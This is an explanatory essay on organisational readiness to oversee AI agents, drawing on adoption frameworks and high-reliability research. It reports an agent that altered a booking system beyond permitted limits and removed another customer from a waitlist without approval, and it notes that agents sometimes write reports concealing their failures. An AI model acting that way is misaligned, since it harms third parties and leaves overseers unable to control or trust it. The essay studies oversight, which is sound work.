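# Organisational readiness to oversee AI agents in hospitals, utilities and defence

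## What does it take for an institution to oversee an AI agent?

Organisational readiness to oversee AI agents is the extent to which an institution has, before an agent goes live, the people, roles, procedures and shared commitment needed to oversee it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions in other systems over several steps, with limited human direction. Oversight means people watching what an agent does, judging it, and stopping or correcting it when needed. An overseer is a person assigned to do this, whether or not they also use the agent. Hospitals, utilities and armed forces are giving agents work that their staff must then oversee. The people running these institutions need to know which features of an organisation predict that oversight will work.

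AI agents choose and carry out a series of actions, unlike two older kinds of software. A predictive model only turns data into an estimate. In a hospital, it might score each patient's chance of being readmitted within a month, and a nurse then decides whom to phone. An agent with the same job might pick the patients, book their appointments and message the pharmacy, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Rule-based automation does act, but only by rules that an engineer wrote beforehand. A utility's protective relay, for example, opens a breaker whenever the current passes a set limit. The utility's agent might read fault reports, reorder the week's maintenance and send out crews, in a sequence nobody set in advance. On a defence staff, a model may forecast which units will run short of fuel and a rule may flag any unit below a threshold, while an agent might find spare stock,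 choose between two depots and file the transfer orders. Agents also differ from chatbots. In the terms of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), generative AI makes content for people to use, while agents take actions.

AI agents carry added risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A bad prediction has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can act without approval. In a case from August 2026, described in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user altered an Australian booking system to reserve places outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user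 had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it.

### Control, and three ways to oversee

Control means building in limits before an agent runs. A hospital can let an agent read prescriptions but not change them, and a utility can cap the number of valves an agent may move in an hour. Oversight requires a person and begins once the agent is running.

Researchers differ on where control ends and oversight begins. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, largely treat halting a system mid-run as control, and use "oversight" mostly for later review and governance. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that includes both monitoring a system and intervening in it. The wider definition suits a ward or a control room better, because the same person there often both watches the system and stops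 it.

Control and oversight fail under different conditions. Control relies on built-in limits, which require someone to specify in advance what the system may do, but an institution buys an agent largely because nobody can list all the steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) therefore conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone must judge an agent's actions while it works. Some processes run too fast for this kind of oversight. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injection in a car, where only a built-in limit can help.

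After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that a human review, approve and monitor what agents do. Reviewing, approving and monitoring are separate tasks that fail in different ways.

When an agent needs approval before each action, it proposes a step and waits. How much control this gives the approver depends on what they can see. A person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one step, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. For example, the plan may say "move the scan to Thursday" while the agent enters the wrong patient's number. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the request is just a notification. Requiring approval for every step can also produce so many requests that approvers stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue.

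Under monitoring with a power to intervene, the agent runs while a person watches and can stop it. The person has to see a problem coming, understand it and stop the agent before the harm is done. Mitchell and colleagues stress that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. When several agents work together, it can also be hard to see which one went wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against agents, and some actions may be impossible to undo.

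Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards removes the time pressure. It works where the institution can reverse a mistake without serious harm or expense, as banks sometimes do with fraudulent payments. In a hospital, that includes booking appointments but not giving drugs, since a dose cannot be taken back. The reviewer also needs an accurate record of what happened, perhaps over hundreds of steps, and agents sometimes produce reports that conceal their failures.

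Most institutions will have to combine these approaches. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes real-time intervention for irreversible actions, with software that traces which planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval and lets the others continue. Without something like this, the queue of held actions becomes a bottleneck, and managers have a reason to require approval for fewer actions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency likewise tells government bodies to have a process for intervening in irreversible or high-risk actions and to document escalation pathways. However, *Regulating AI Agents* notes that effective oversight can cancel the advantage of having an autonomous system, and an organisation that bought an agent to save staff time will have to roster staff to oversee it.

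### Why people make poor monitors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, but some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. Doctors trained in AI are also susceptible. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained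 Physicians*, all 44 participants had taken 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those whose chatbot advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic accuracy than those with clean advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped. Both experiments tested advice rather than actions, and both used very high error rates. A real agent may make fewer errors, which would do less damage but could also give people less reason to stay suspicious.

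*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a process can make the remaining human job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who typically has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. When little happens, even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. Taking over is also hard, because unused skills fade and because someone who must act suddenly has had no time to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to do this. The company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge adds that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention,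 may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's short paper uses other people's experiments to make an argument about process plants and flight decks. Mitchell and colleagues apply that argument to AI agents, relying largely on studies of chatbots and coding tools. It fits agents well, with one difference: Bainbridge's operators struggle to monitor a process in which too little happens, whereas people overseeing an agent may have too much to follow. Her advice on very fast failures still seems right. She said that such failures need a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

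### Oversight as a chain

For oversight to prevent harm, someone has to notice the problem and judge it correctly. The problem then has to reach a person with the authority to act, who has to act in time. An oversight failure is a harmful or unauthorised action that the people responsible for oversight did not notice or did not stop in time. A breakdown at any of these four steps is enough to cause one.

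The framework of Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight, sets out five preconditions that fit this chain. Noticing requires that information about the problem be available and that the overseer detect it. Judging requires the overseer to interpret that information. The overseer must then be able to act, which includes having formal authority and coordinating with any other overseers, and the intervention must be feasible at that moment. The framework also distinguishes overseers by how close they are to the work. A radiologist corrects one AI-written report in real time, a systems team looks for drift across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. They may have to pass warnings to one another, since a radiologist who sees the same error five times cannot retrain the model.

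The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them. Even if both were competent and attentive, each might assume the other was handling a concern, and neither would act. The exercise shows that the template can expose a gap on paper, but the researchers did not measure whether institutions that use it have fewer accidents.

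Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose a hospital's agent rearranges outpatient appointments and now and then makes a harmful change. Staff notice 80% of these changes and judge 90% of the noticed ones correctly. Of those, 70% reach someone with authority, who acts in time in 90% of cases. The share that the hospital stops is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45

or fewer than half, though no single figure looks scandalous. If the hospital raises the third link to 0.95, say by putting one duty manager's name and number on every screen, the result rises to about 0.62. Perfect noticing, with the third link still at 0.7, would give only 0.57. A better dashboard would be the wrong purchase for this hospital.

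Multiplying like this assumes that each figure is conditional on the link before it. The 70% is a share of the problems that staff have already noticed and judged correctly, not of all problems. Testing each link in a separate drill can produce figures that don't meet this condition. Suppose half the problems arise on quiet shifts, when staff notice 90% and would judge 90% correctly, and half on busy shifts, when both figures are 50%. Each link averages 70%, which suggests that staff notice and correctly judge 49% of problems. The true share is 53%, because most of the problems staff notice occur on quiet shifts, when their judgement is also better. This average also hides the lower share on busy shifts, which is 25%.

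*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes that evaluators measure detection, the quality and speed of intervention, the overseer's mental load and the quality of recovery, instead of checking that an approval button exists. This is close to measuring each link in the chain of oversight.

Organisations can improve each step of oversight, from noticing and judging a problem to getting a warning to someone with authority in time. Staffing affects the first two steps, because there must be enough people with time to look, and they must know the work well enough to see that a dose or a valve setting is odd. Role clarity affects whether the problem reaches someone with authority. A nurse who knows which named person answers for the agent does not have to ask around, and a nurse who may stop the agent does not have to pass the warning on first. Escalation, which means passing a concern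 to someone with the authority or skill to act on it, affects both whether the warning arrives and whether it arrives soon enough. If a call takes ten minutes to reach the manager and the agent needs two minutes to cancel a clinic, the manager will hear too late to prevent the cancellation, even if everyone follows procedure.

### Six claims and a rival

There is little direct evidence on how people oversee AI agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes existing research on overseeing AI as largely either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. This section must therefore rely on older fields, including research on how organisations adopt new technology and on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. The table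 compares six claims drawn from these fields, about staffing, role clarity and escalation, with the main competing account.

| Name | Statement | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Workload claim | Oversight fails more often where items needing judgement arrive faster than the overseers on duty can examine them | Staffing |
| Practice claim | Oversight fails more often where overseers cannot do the task themselves or no longer practise it | Staffing |
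| Owner claim | Oversight fails more often where no named person in the institution answers for the agent, its access and its retirement | Role clarity |
| Authority claim | Oversight fails more often where the person watching may not stop the agent without permission | Role clarity |
| Time claim | Oversight fails more often where a warning takes longer to reach someone who can stop the agent than the agent takes to do lasting harm | Escalation |
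| Warning claim | Oversight fails more often where earlier near misses or objections went unreported or unanswered | Escalation |
| Design explanation | An incident is better explained by the system's permissions, interface or coupling than by the organisation around it | Rival view |

Coupling here means how quickly and directly a change in one part of a system sets off changes in others. Someone who favours the design explanation would ask why the gym's booking system let one customer's software delete another customer's place, and would expect a better rota or a clearer job description to help little. This objection is serious, and probably right in the gym case. The two explanations are harder to separate in a hospital or a utility, because a staff member usually decides which permissions the agent gets.

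## Do technology adoption frameworks predict safe oversight, or only successful uptake?

Researchers have studied for decades why some organisations take up a new technology while others ignore it or give it up. Managers, especially in health care, use frameworks from this research to judge whether a workplace is ready for a change, so the frameworks are a natural place to look for signs that an institution can oversee an AI agent. However, researchers designed the four frameworks described here to explain whether organisations adopt a technology, use it well and keep using it. The frameworks mostly leave out whether anyone notices when the technology goes wrong.

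### What the frameworks explain

The technology–organisation–environment framework dates from a 1990 book edited by Louis Tornatzky and Mitchell Fleischer. Researchers usually credit the two editors, but Rocco DePietro, Edith Wiarda and Fleischer wrote the chapter, according to TheorizeIt's *Technology-organization-environment framework*, an entry in a wiki of information systems theories. The framework uses three contexts to explain why a firm adopts a technology. The technological context covers the relevant equipment and processes inside and outside the firm. The organisational context includes the firm's size, how centralised it is, its staff and its spare resources (slack). The environmental context includes competitors, the economy and regulation. A researcher using the framework might expect a utility with spare engineers and rivals that already run AI agents to adopt them sooner than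 an overstretched utility with no rivals.

*Technology-Organization-Environment Meta-Review and Construct Analysis* (2023) reports more than 80 published empirical studies using the framework, all on stages of adoption. In *Processes of Technological Innovation*, Tornatzky and Lemer (1992) wrote that innovation "is not necessarily good", and that neither theory nor research showed innovative groups to be reliably more productive. But a study with adoption as its outcome counts firms that adopted useful and dangerous technologies alike.

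The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) comes from health care. Damschroder, Aron and colleagues (2009) assembled it in *Fostering implementation of health services research findings into practice* because existing theories overlapped heavily while each left out something important. It is one of the most widely used frameworks in its field, with more than 10,000 citations according to *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide*. The revised version, published by Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022) in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*, has 48 constructs, such as staffing, culture and funding, in five domains: the innovation, the outer setting, the inner setting, the individuals and the process of implementation. Researchers judge how far each construct is present and use the results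 to predict or explain how effectively an organisation implements the innovation.

The companion paper *Conceptualizing outcomes for use with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR)* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2022) separates implementation outcomes from innovation outcomes. Implementation outcomes are whether an organisation decides to use an innovation, uses it and keeps using it. Innovation outcomes are the innovation's effects on the people who receive it, deliver it or make decisions about it, and they include whether a service is safe. The CFIR does not cover the causes of innovation outcomes. A hospital that runs an agent in every clinic for five years would therefore count as an implementation success, even if the agent harmed patients.

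In *Beyond Adoption*, Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017) studied why so many health technologies never get past a pilot. They reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and followed six British programmes for up to three years, with 165 interviews and more than 400 hours of observation. From this work they developed the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). Its users classify seven domains as simple, complicated or complex: the illness, the technology, its value, the people expected to use it, the organisation, the wider context and adaptation over time. Programmes that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine. Researchers still use NASSS for new technology, including AI systems that monitor older people (*Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care*).

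NASSS includes safety as one part of a question about a technology's value, alongside desirability, effectiveness and cost. One of the six programmes shows why this is a problem for anyone interested in oversight. Nurses in a community heart failure service tried consulting patients by video. They considered a physical examination essential, many patients had several illnesses, and in most cases the risks seemed to outweigh the benefits. The service put video consultations on hold. This is a disappointing result in a study of uptake, but it may well have been good oversight, because people who knew the work judged the tool unsuitable and stopped using it.

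### How readiness is supposed to work

Weiner (2009), in *A theory of organizational readiness for change*, gives the most detailed account of what happens between a planned change and its success. Suppose a hospital plans to let an agent rearrange outpatient appointments. Staff first consider whether the change is worth having. One nurse may want shorter queues, and another may trust the manager who proposed it. Whatever their reasons, the more they value the change overall, the stronger their change commitment, which is a shared resolve to carry it out. People can also commit because they have to or feel they ought to, but commitment is strongest when they want to.

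Staff also judge whether they can carry out the change. They consider the task demands (what needs doing, in what order and how long it will take), then whether they have the people, money and information for it. Finally, they consider the situation, including whether there is enough time and whether internal politics will get in the way. If they conclude together that they can do it, this shared belief is called change efficacy.

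Readiness is highest when commitment and efficacy are both high. People then start sooner, work harder, persist through setbacks and help in ways their jobs do not require. The immediate result is effective implementation, which Weiner defines as consistent, high-quality early use. In his example, staff at a health centre with high readiness use a new diabetes registry skilfully and regularly, while staff at an unready centre use it inconsistently.

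Readiness in this theory is specific to one change. A hospital with good managers and a history of successful projects could be ready for electronic records but not for a new scheduling system. Readiness also has to be shared among staff. If half of them feel ready and half do not, their average score does not reflect how any of them feel.

In Weiner's theory, change efficacy is staff's confidence that they can carry out a change, and he is explicit that it is not an assessment of their knowledge or skill. Staff can overestimate their abilities, particularly if they have little direct experience of the task. Weiner also states that readiness does not guarantee better quality or safety, because a badly designed change will bring no benefit however faithfully people carry it out.

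### Do readiness scores predict anything?

The main questionnaire based on Weiner's theory is Organizational Readiness for Implementing Change, or ORIC. *Organizational readiness for implementing change* (Shea, Jacobs and colleagues, 2014) reports four studies that tested it. In the first, 98 students judged whether draft statements matched the concepts they were meant to measure. In the second, 140 students each read one of four descriptions of a hospital about to change how it used electronic records. The descriptions varied in how committed and how capable the staff seemed. Students rated the hospital on statements such as "People who work here are committed to implementing this change". Ten statements remained after this study, five on commitment and five on efficacy, and each set had high internal consistency (alpha coefficients of 0.92 and 0.88). The third study reanalysed the same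 ratings at the level of the hospital.

The fourth study, a survey of 311 staff of international charities that were planning to use mobile technology to monitor health programmes, gave weaker results. Among the students, the hospital they had read about accounted for 72% of the variation in commitment ratings and 51% in efficacy ratings. Among the charity staff, the employer accounted for only 9% and 2%, and the 2% was not statistically significant. Figures this low are common in health care research, and colleagues within most of the charities did agree with one another. The problem was that the ten charities in this analysis all scored fairly high, with averages between about 3.4 and 4.5 out of 5. Such a score gives a manager little help in judging whether a confident organisation is also capable.

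Shea and colleagues warn that a single respondent, such as a chief executive, is unlikely to give valid data about a whole organisation. In *Organizational Factors Moderating Changes in Tobacco Use Dependence Care Delivery*, a 2021 study of addiction treatment centres, only the centres' leaders filled in the questionnaire, and their answers about whether the change was valuable hardly varied. An executive who has just signed a contract for an AI agent would probably answer much as they did.

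Shea and colleagues left open whether ORIC scores predict how well implementation goes. Earlier evidence on readiness scores was limited. *The relationship between baseline Organizational Readiness to Change Assessment subscale scores*, a 2010 case study, cites a review that found only four studies linking readiness scores to results for a whole organisation. Three came from business, and all four measured readiness and results at the same time, which is a serious weakness because staff whose project is going well are likely to report that they were ready for it.

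Later reviews have not settled the question. *Unpacking organizational readiness for change* (Miake-Lye, Delevan and colleagues, 2020) compared published questionnaires and found it still unclear how best to measure readiness. *Organizational readiness for change* (Caci, Nyantakyi and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence on whether readiness matters for implementation as ambiguous and notes that past studies used various theories and measures. The CFIR's developers dropped "readiness for implementation" as a construct in 2022 because researchers could not agree on what it consists of.

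Researchers have since improved the designs by measuring readiness first and results later, but the results they measure are still about use. *Exploring organizational readiness for the early adoption of a digital obesity prevention* programme, a Swedish study from 2026, surveyed child health nurses and then counted how many families had access to the programme after 19 weeks. Another Swedish study from the same year, *Associations between organizational readiness and implementation fidelity in national implementation*, tracked at three, six and nine months how faithfully maternity staff used a digital tool for documenting labour. Faithful use is closer to what an overseer needs, since a properly completed record can reveal a problem. Neither outcome measures how many errors staff caught or missed.

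### Readiness tools for AI

Some newer tools deal with AI directly. *Shaping Safer AI Adoption*, from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, describes the AI Readiness Project, which was commissioned by NHS England and the Health Foundation, a British charity. The project separates decision-making readiness from implementation readiness. An organisation has decision-making readiness if it can make an informed choice about whether to adopt a particular AI tool, given the likely benefits and harms in its own setting. It has implementation readiness if it can then put the tool into practice safely. This improves on the older frameworks because a hospital that examines an agent and turns it down can still count as ready.

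The project has produced a framework and a checklist. The framework lists types of harm, such as harm to operations or to the workforce, and types of control, including staff skills, organisational structure and monitoring. Hospital staff then use the checklist to assess a specific tool by identifying what could go wrong, matching each harm to an existing control and dealing with the gaps. The team refined this work in workshops with professionals and the public, and is validating it through a national survey and interviews with care providers. These methods can establish that staff understand the checklist and find it useful. To learn whether it predicts safety, researchers would have to score many hospitals before launch and compare their incidents afterwards, and the AI and Digital Regulations Service mentions no such comparison. The checklist would also not cover agents that staff install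 without approval.

Two recent papers offer advice for hospital leaders and give more attention to safety than the general frameworks do. *Preparing healthcare organisations for using artificial intelligence effectively* (Scott, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2025) recommends a governance group, a register of every AI tool in use and a way of assessing each tool's risks. *A blueprint for transformation* (Reddy, Braga and colleagues) draws on literature up to February 2026 and combines readiness assessment with governance and continuous evaluation. The first is a set of recommendations and the second is a narrative review, so neither tests whether hospitals that follow the advice have fewer incidents.

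### Ready to adopt, unready to supervise

Adopting a technology well and supervising it well probably take different skills, which makes the gap in the evidence more important. An organisation can have enthusiastic staff, a generous budget and a popular project leader, and still have nobody who checks what the agent does outside working hours.

Some features that help adoption could make oversight worse. In Weiner's theory, staff who are ready for a change persist through setbacks. Persistence is useful when the setback is minor, such as a forgotten password, but after a near miss the right response may be to stop. In NASSS, widespread support is a good sign and powerful opponents are a source of difficulty, but an opponent may have seen the agent make a dangerous mistake. Greenhalgh and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that systems meant to automate work and assure safety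 can leave staff less time to talk to each other, hide important trends in data and bypass clinical judgement.

Successful uptake also increases the amount of work to oversee. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent makes 1,000 appointment changes a week, 1 in 200 is harmful, and staff stop 60% of the harmful ones. Two of the five harmful changes get through each week. The project goes well, other clinics join, and the agent now makes 4,000 changes a week, of which 20 are harmful. If staff still stop 60%, eight get through, so the harm has quadrupled even though staff are no less competent. They would have to stop 90% to get back to two a week.

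Implementation and oversight also differ in timing. In the 2022 revision, Damschroder and colleagues distinguish the innovation, which continues, from the work of implementing it, which ends. When project teams break up and trainers move on, oversight of an agent has hardly begun.

Defenders of the adoption frameworks can reply that resources, training and leadership serve both purposes. An organisation with no spare staff will struggle both to introduce an agent and to watch it. Tornatzky and Lemer give an example from US Army buildings, where new digital heating and ventilation controls worked badly at first, largely because maintenance staff had too little training. After that, it was very hard to get such controls considered for new buildings. Both tasks also need funding, and several organisations that Greenhalgh and colleagues studied did not seem to realise that they needed a budget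 for running the technology as well as buying it. Scott and colleagues recommend protected, paid time for staff to train on AI tools, which would help both the staff who use a tool and those who check it.

This reply is partly right. An institution without these resources is unlikely to adopt agents or oversee them well, so a very low readiness score is probably a bad sign for oversight too. A high score is much less informative, because it does not show what the resources are for. Training can teach staff to give an agent instructions without showing them its mistakes. Even training in critical evaluation did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from planted errors. Leaders who want the project to succeed may fund the launch generously but provide no money for overseeing the agent at night.

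A better defence uses Weiner's point that readiness is specific to one change. Introducing an agent and introducing a routine for overseeing it are two changes, and a hospital could assess its readiness for each. Staff might be keen on the agent and confident they can use it, but doubt that they have the time or knowledge to review its decisions. Comparing the two sets of answers would show the gap that worries critics. This would take little effort to try, but it would still measure confidence, so the hospital would also need to test whether staff can catch planted errors.

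### What carries over to the practice and owner claims

The practice claim concerns overseers who cannot do the task themselves or no longer practise it, and the owner claim concerns agents that no named person is accountable for. Some adoption constructs support these claims if "using the technology" is read as "overseeing the agent", but others are not clearly relevant to either claim.

| Construct | Framework | Does it carry over? |
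|---|---|---|
| Capability: the knowledge and skills a role needs | CFIR | Yes, to the practice claim, if the role is overseer |
| Access to training and guidance | CFIR | Partly, to the practice claim, if training covers the task as well as the tool |
| Slack: spare staff and money | Technology–organisation–environment | Partly, to the practice claim, if staff use the spare time to practise |
| Planning: roles and responsibilities set in advance | CFIR | Yes, to the owner claim, if the roles continue after launch |
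| Who will do the work of implementation | NASSS | Partly, to the owner claim, since it covers the launch more than the years after |
| Change efficacy: shared confidence | Weiner's theory | No, because confident staff may lack the skill |
| Change valence: how much staff value the change | Weiner's theory | No, because wanting an agent does not help anyone check it |
| Sustainment: continued use | CFIR | No, because an owner must sometimes end that use |

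The frameworks support the part of the practice claim that says people need skills for their role, but they barely cover skills that fade. A nurse who has never booked a clinic by hand and one who last did so three years ago may be equally good at using the agent. If Bainbridge is right that unused skills decay, long and successful use makes the problem worse, because staff go longer without practising the work they must judge. A hospital would need to measure these skills separately, for instance by having overseers occasionally do the task without the agent.

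The AI-specific advice supports the owner claim more directly than the general frameworks do. Scott and colleagues propose a register that lists the people responsible for each tool, its authorised users and its last review date. They also want hospitals to set criteria for withdrawing a tool, and to designate staff who can switch it off and manage the work that has come to depend on it. The CFIR has a role for implementation leads, but a lead whose job ends at launch cannot answer for an agent still running two years later. A champion is not an obvious choice of owner either, because the person who persuaded colleagues to accept the agent may be slow to recommend retiring it.

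## What do high-reliability organisations do differently, and does it make them safe?

Adoption frameworks barely cover fading skills or who monitors a system years after launch. Research on high-reliability organisations covers both because it began with studies of people who run dangerous equipment every day.

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, noticed how many disasters seemed to have organisational causes, and decided to study organisations that could easily have had a disaster but had not. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant owned by the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric. They mostly watched people work, because they did not yet know what to ask in a questionnaire.

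### What the researchers saw at sea

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), the most detailed early account, followed two aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, through training and across the Pacific. One routine shows how the crews caught errors. Before an aircraft lands and hooks a cable, crews below deck must set four engines to absorb its speed and weight. If they set the weight too high, the cable can tear off the hook, and if they set it too low, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck. Crew members repeat the settings in two places while as many as a dozen people around the ship listen. Experienced listeners barely follow the words but react almost at once to any departure from the expected routine. By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, with about a million settings, and had no recorded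 case of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting.

An aircraft carrier has no room for extra staff, so the Navy gets spare capacity from its existing units and crew. Units normally work below their limit and can take over from one that fails. Most officers know several jobs besides their own, and some people in the ship's combat centre are there only to watch.

Training is continuous, partly because almost the whole crew changes every forty months or so. At any moment, nearly everyone is both teaching and learning. Rochlin and colleagues thought this turnover helped, because newcomers kept questioning habits that a settled crew would have stopped noticing. They also saw the Navy cut one ship's preparation period by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This supports the claim about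 practice, but it is only one ship, and the researchers gave no accident figures for it.

The Navy has a steep hierarchy, but on the flight deck even the lowest-ranked sailor who sees a danger must halt operations without asking first, and is not punished for being wrong. Roberts describes a similar shift in all three organisations, with routine decisions following rank and emergency decisions moving to whoever knows most about the problem.

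### Five principles and a fire

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, soon joined the Berkeley group. In 1999 he, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reduced the findings to five habits that together keep people alert to small errors. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) explains these habits through a case where they were largely missing. In May 2000 a crew lit a planned fire on 300 acres at Cerro Grande in New Mexico, to burn off fuel before a wildfire could reach it. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and caused about $1 billion of damage.

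Preoccupation with failure means treating a small lapse as a possible symptom of something larger. At Cerro Grande, the crew could not put out the inner edge of their first fire line, so they let it burn. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, gives a better example, in which a sailor was commended for reporting a lost tool even though the report grounded every aircraft. In an interview with Coutu, an editor at Harvard Business Review, Weick describes a case even closer to overseeing an agent, in which nuclear control-room operators take note whenever an automatic system responds unexpectedly. Staff overseeing a hospital's appointment agent would likewise log a case where it booked, cancelled and rebooked the same patient, even if the patient ended up in the right slot. After a month with no errors, they would plant a few to check that somebody was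 still looking for them.

The Cerro Grande plan also relied on a bad simplification. The crew's leader rated the difficulty of the burn on a scale that someone had wrongly posted online. The correct scale would have put it at moderate to high complexity, and he was not qualified to direct a high-complexity burn. Nobody redid the rating on the day. Following the second principle, reluctance to simplify, the crew would have checked the rating against conditions on the hillside. For an agent, the equivalent simplifications are the pre-purchase risk rating and the agent's own summary of its work. A team could redo the rating after each software update, and have a clerk and a pharmacist each read a sample of the agent's raw actions, since they would notice different things.

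Sensitivity to operations means knowing what is happening at the front line now and basing management decisions on it. When the crew's leader asked for fresh firefighters to keep the fire from escaping, the dispatch office replied that it could release them only after he declared that the fire had escaped. The two sides then argued about who would pay. A hospital could have the same argument about extra reviewers for a misbehaving agent unless it decides beforehand that an overseer can call them in before anyone has proved harm.

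Commitment to resilience means being able to contain an error and recover from it, which takes rested people who have practised. By the time help arrived, the remaining firefighters had worked for close to thirty hours and could no longer cope with setbacks. An oversight team would rehearse switching the agent off, restoring the previous bookings and running the clinic by hand.

The fifth principle is deference to expertise. At three in the morning, a man standing next to the fire asked for a fresh crew, but a temporary dispatcher refused because his own supervisor would not be in until seven. For an agent, the principle suggests that a booking clerk's judgement of a dangerous change should count for more than the project manager's. But Weick and Sutcliffe also suggest that people can defer too much. After Paul Gleason, a famous firefighter, took charge, others may have watched less carefully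 because they assumed he would notice anything important. People may treat a capable agent the same way, and automation bias makes this more likely.

The fire illustrates the five principles well but does not test them. Weick and Sutcliffe already had the principles when they read the reports, and hindsight makes it easy to find a lapse to match each one. Planned burns that went well may have had just as many lapses.

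### The pessimists' case

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. His *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued that two properties of a system make serious accidents inevitable in the long run. The first, interactive complexity, means that faults in separate parts can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot see at the time. The second, tight coupling, leaves no slack between steps to pause or try something else. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the system's design and would happen even under good managers.

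Suppose an agent cancels a patient's scan, and within seconds the pharmacy system cancels the sedative and the transport system releases the car. This hospital is tightly coupled. Holding every cancellation for an hour would make the coupling much looser and give a clerk time to notice.

Perrow also thought that managers faced an impossible choice between local and central authority. People on the spot are best placed to handle a strange fault and need the freedom to improvise, but a fast-moving fault leaves no time for discussion, so it needs central control and drilled responses. A system whose faults are both strange and fast-moving would need both kinds of authority at once. The Berkeley group could answer that aircraft carriers switch between the two as the situation changes. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld argued further that alert staff change the system itself, because they understand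 more of its complexity and can interrupt it.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls, even in a case that should have favoured the optimists. The military had money, discipline and layers of backup, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors were preparing to take off when an officer drove towards the runway and signalled them to stop.

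Adding a backup can also create a new way for a system to fail. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, as a second way of finding out whether the Soviet Union had attacked the station. In 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have lost contact with the station and concluded that a war had begun. Adding a second AI agent to check the first is likely to create a similar risk on a smaller scale, because the checker also has access to the institution's systems and makes mistakes.

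Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He also found that secrecy and the wish to avoid blame often kept the military from learning from its near misses, as the warning claim would predict. Optimists can reply that no accidental war happened, and that the officer who stopped the interceptors looks much like someone using authority at the front line. Sagan thought luck played a large part in outcomes like this one. It is hard to say who is right, because nobody knows how many close calls a reliable organisation should have.

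### Reliable is not the same as safe

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues, criticises both camps, mainly for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but an accident can happen even when every part does so. One of Leveson's standard examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The software probably mistook the normal jolt of the legs unfolding for touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still above the surface. Similarly, if one AI agent fills every cancelled appointment slot and another removes every double booking, they could keep bumping the same patient even though each passes its own tests.

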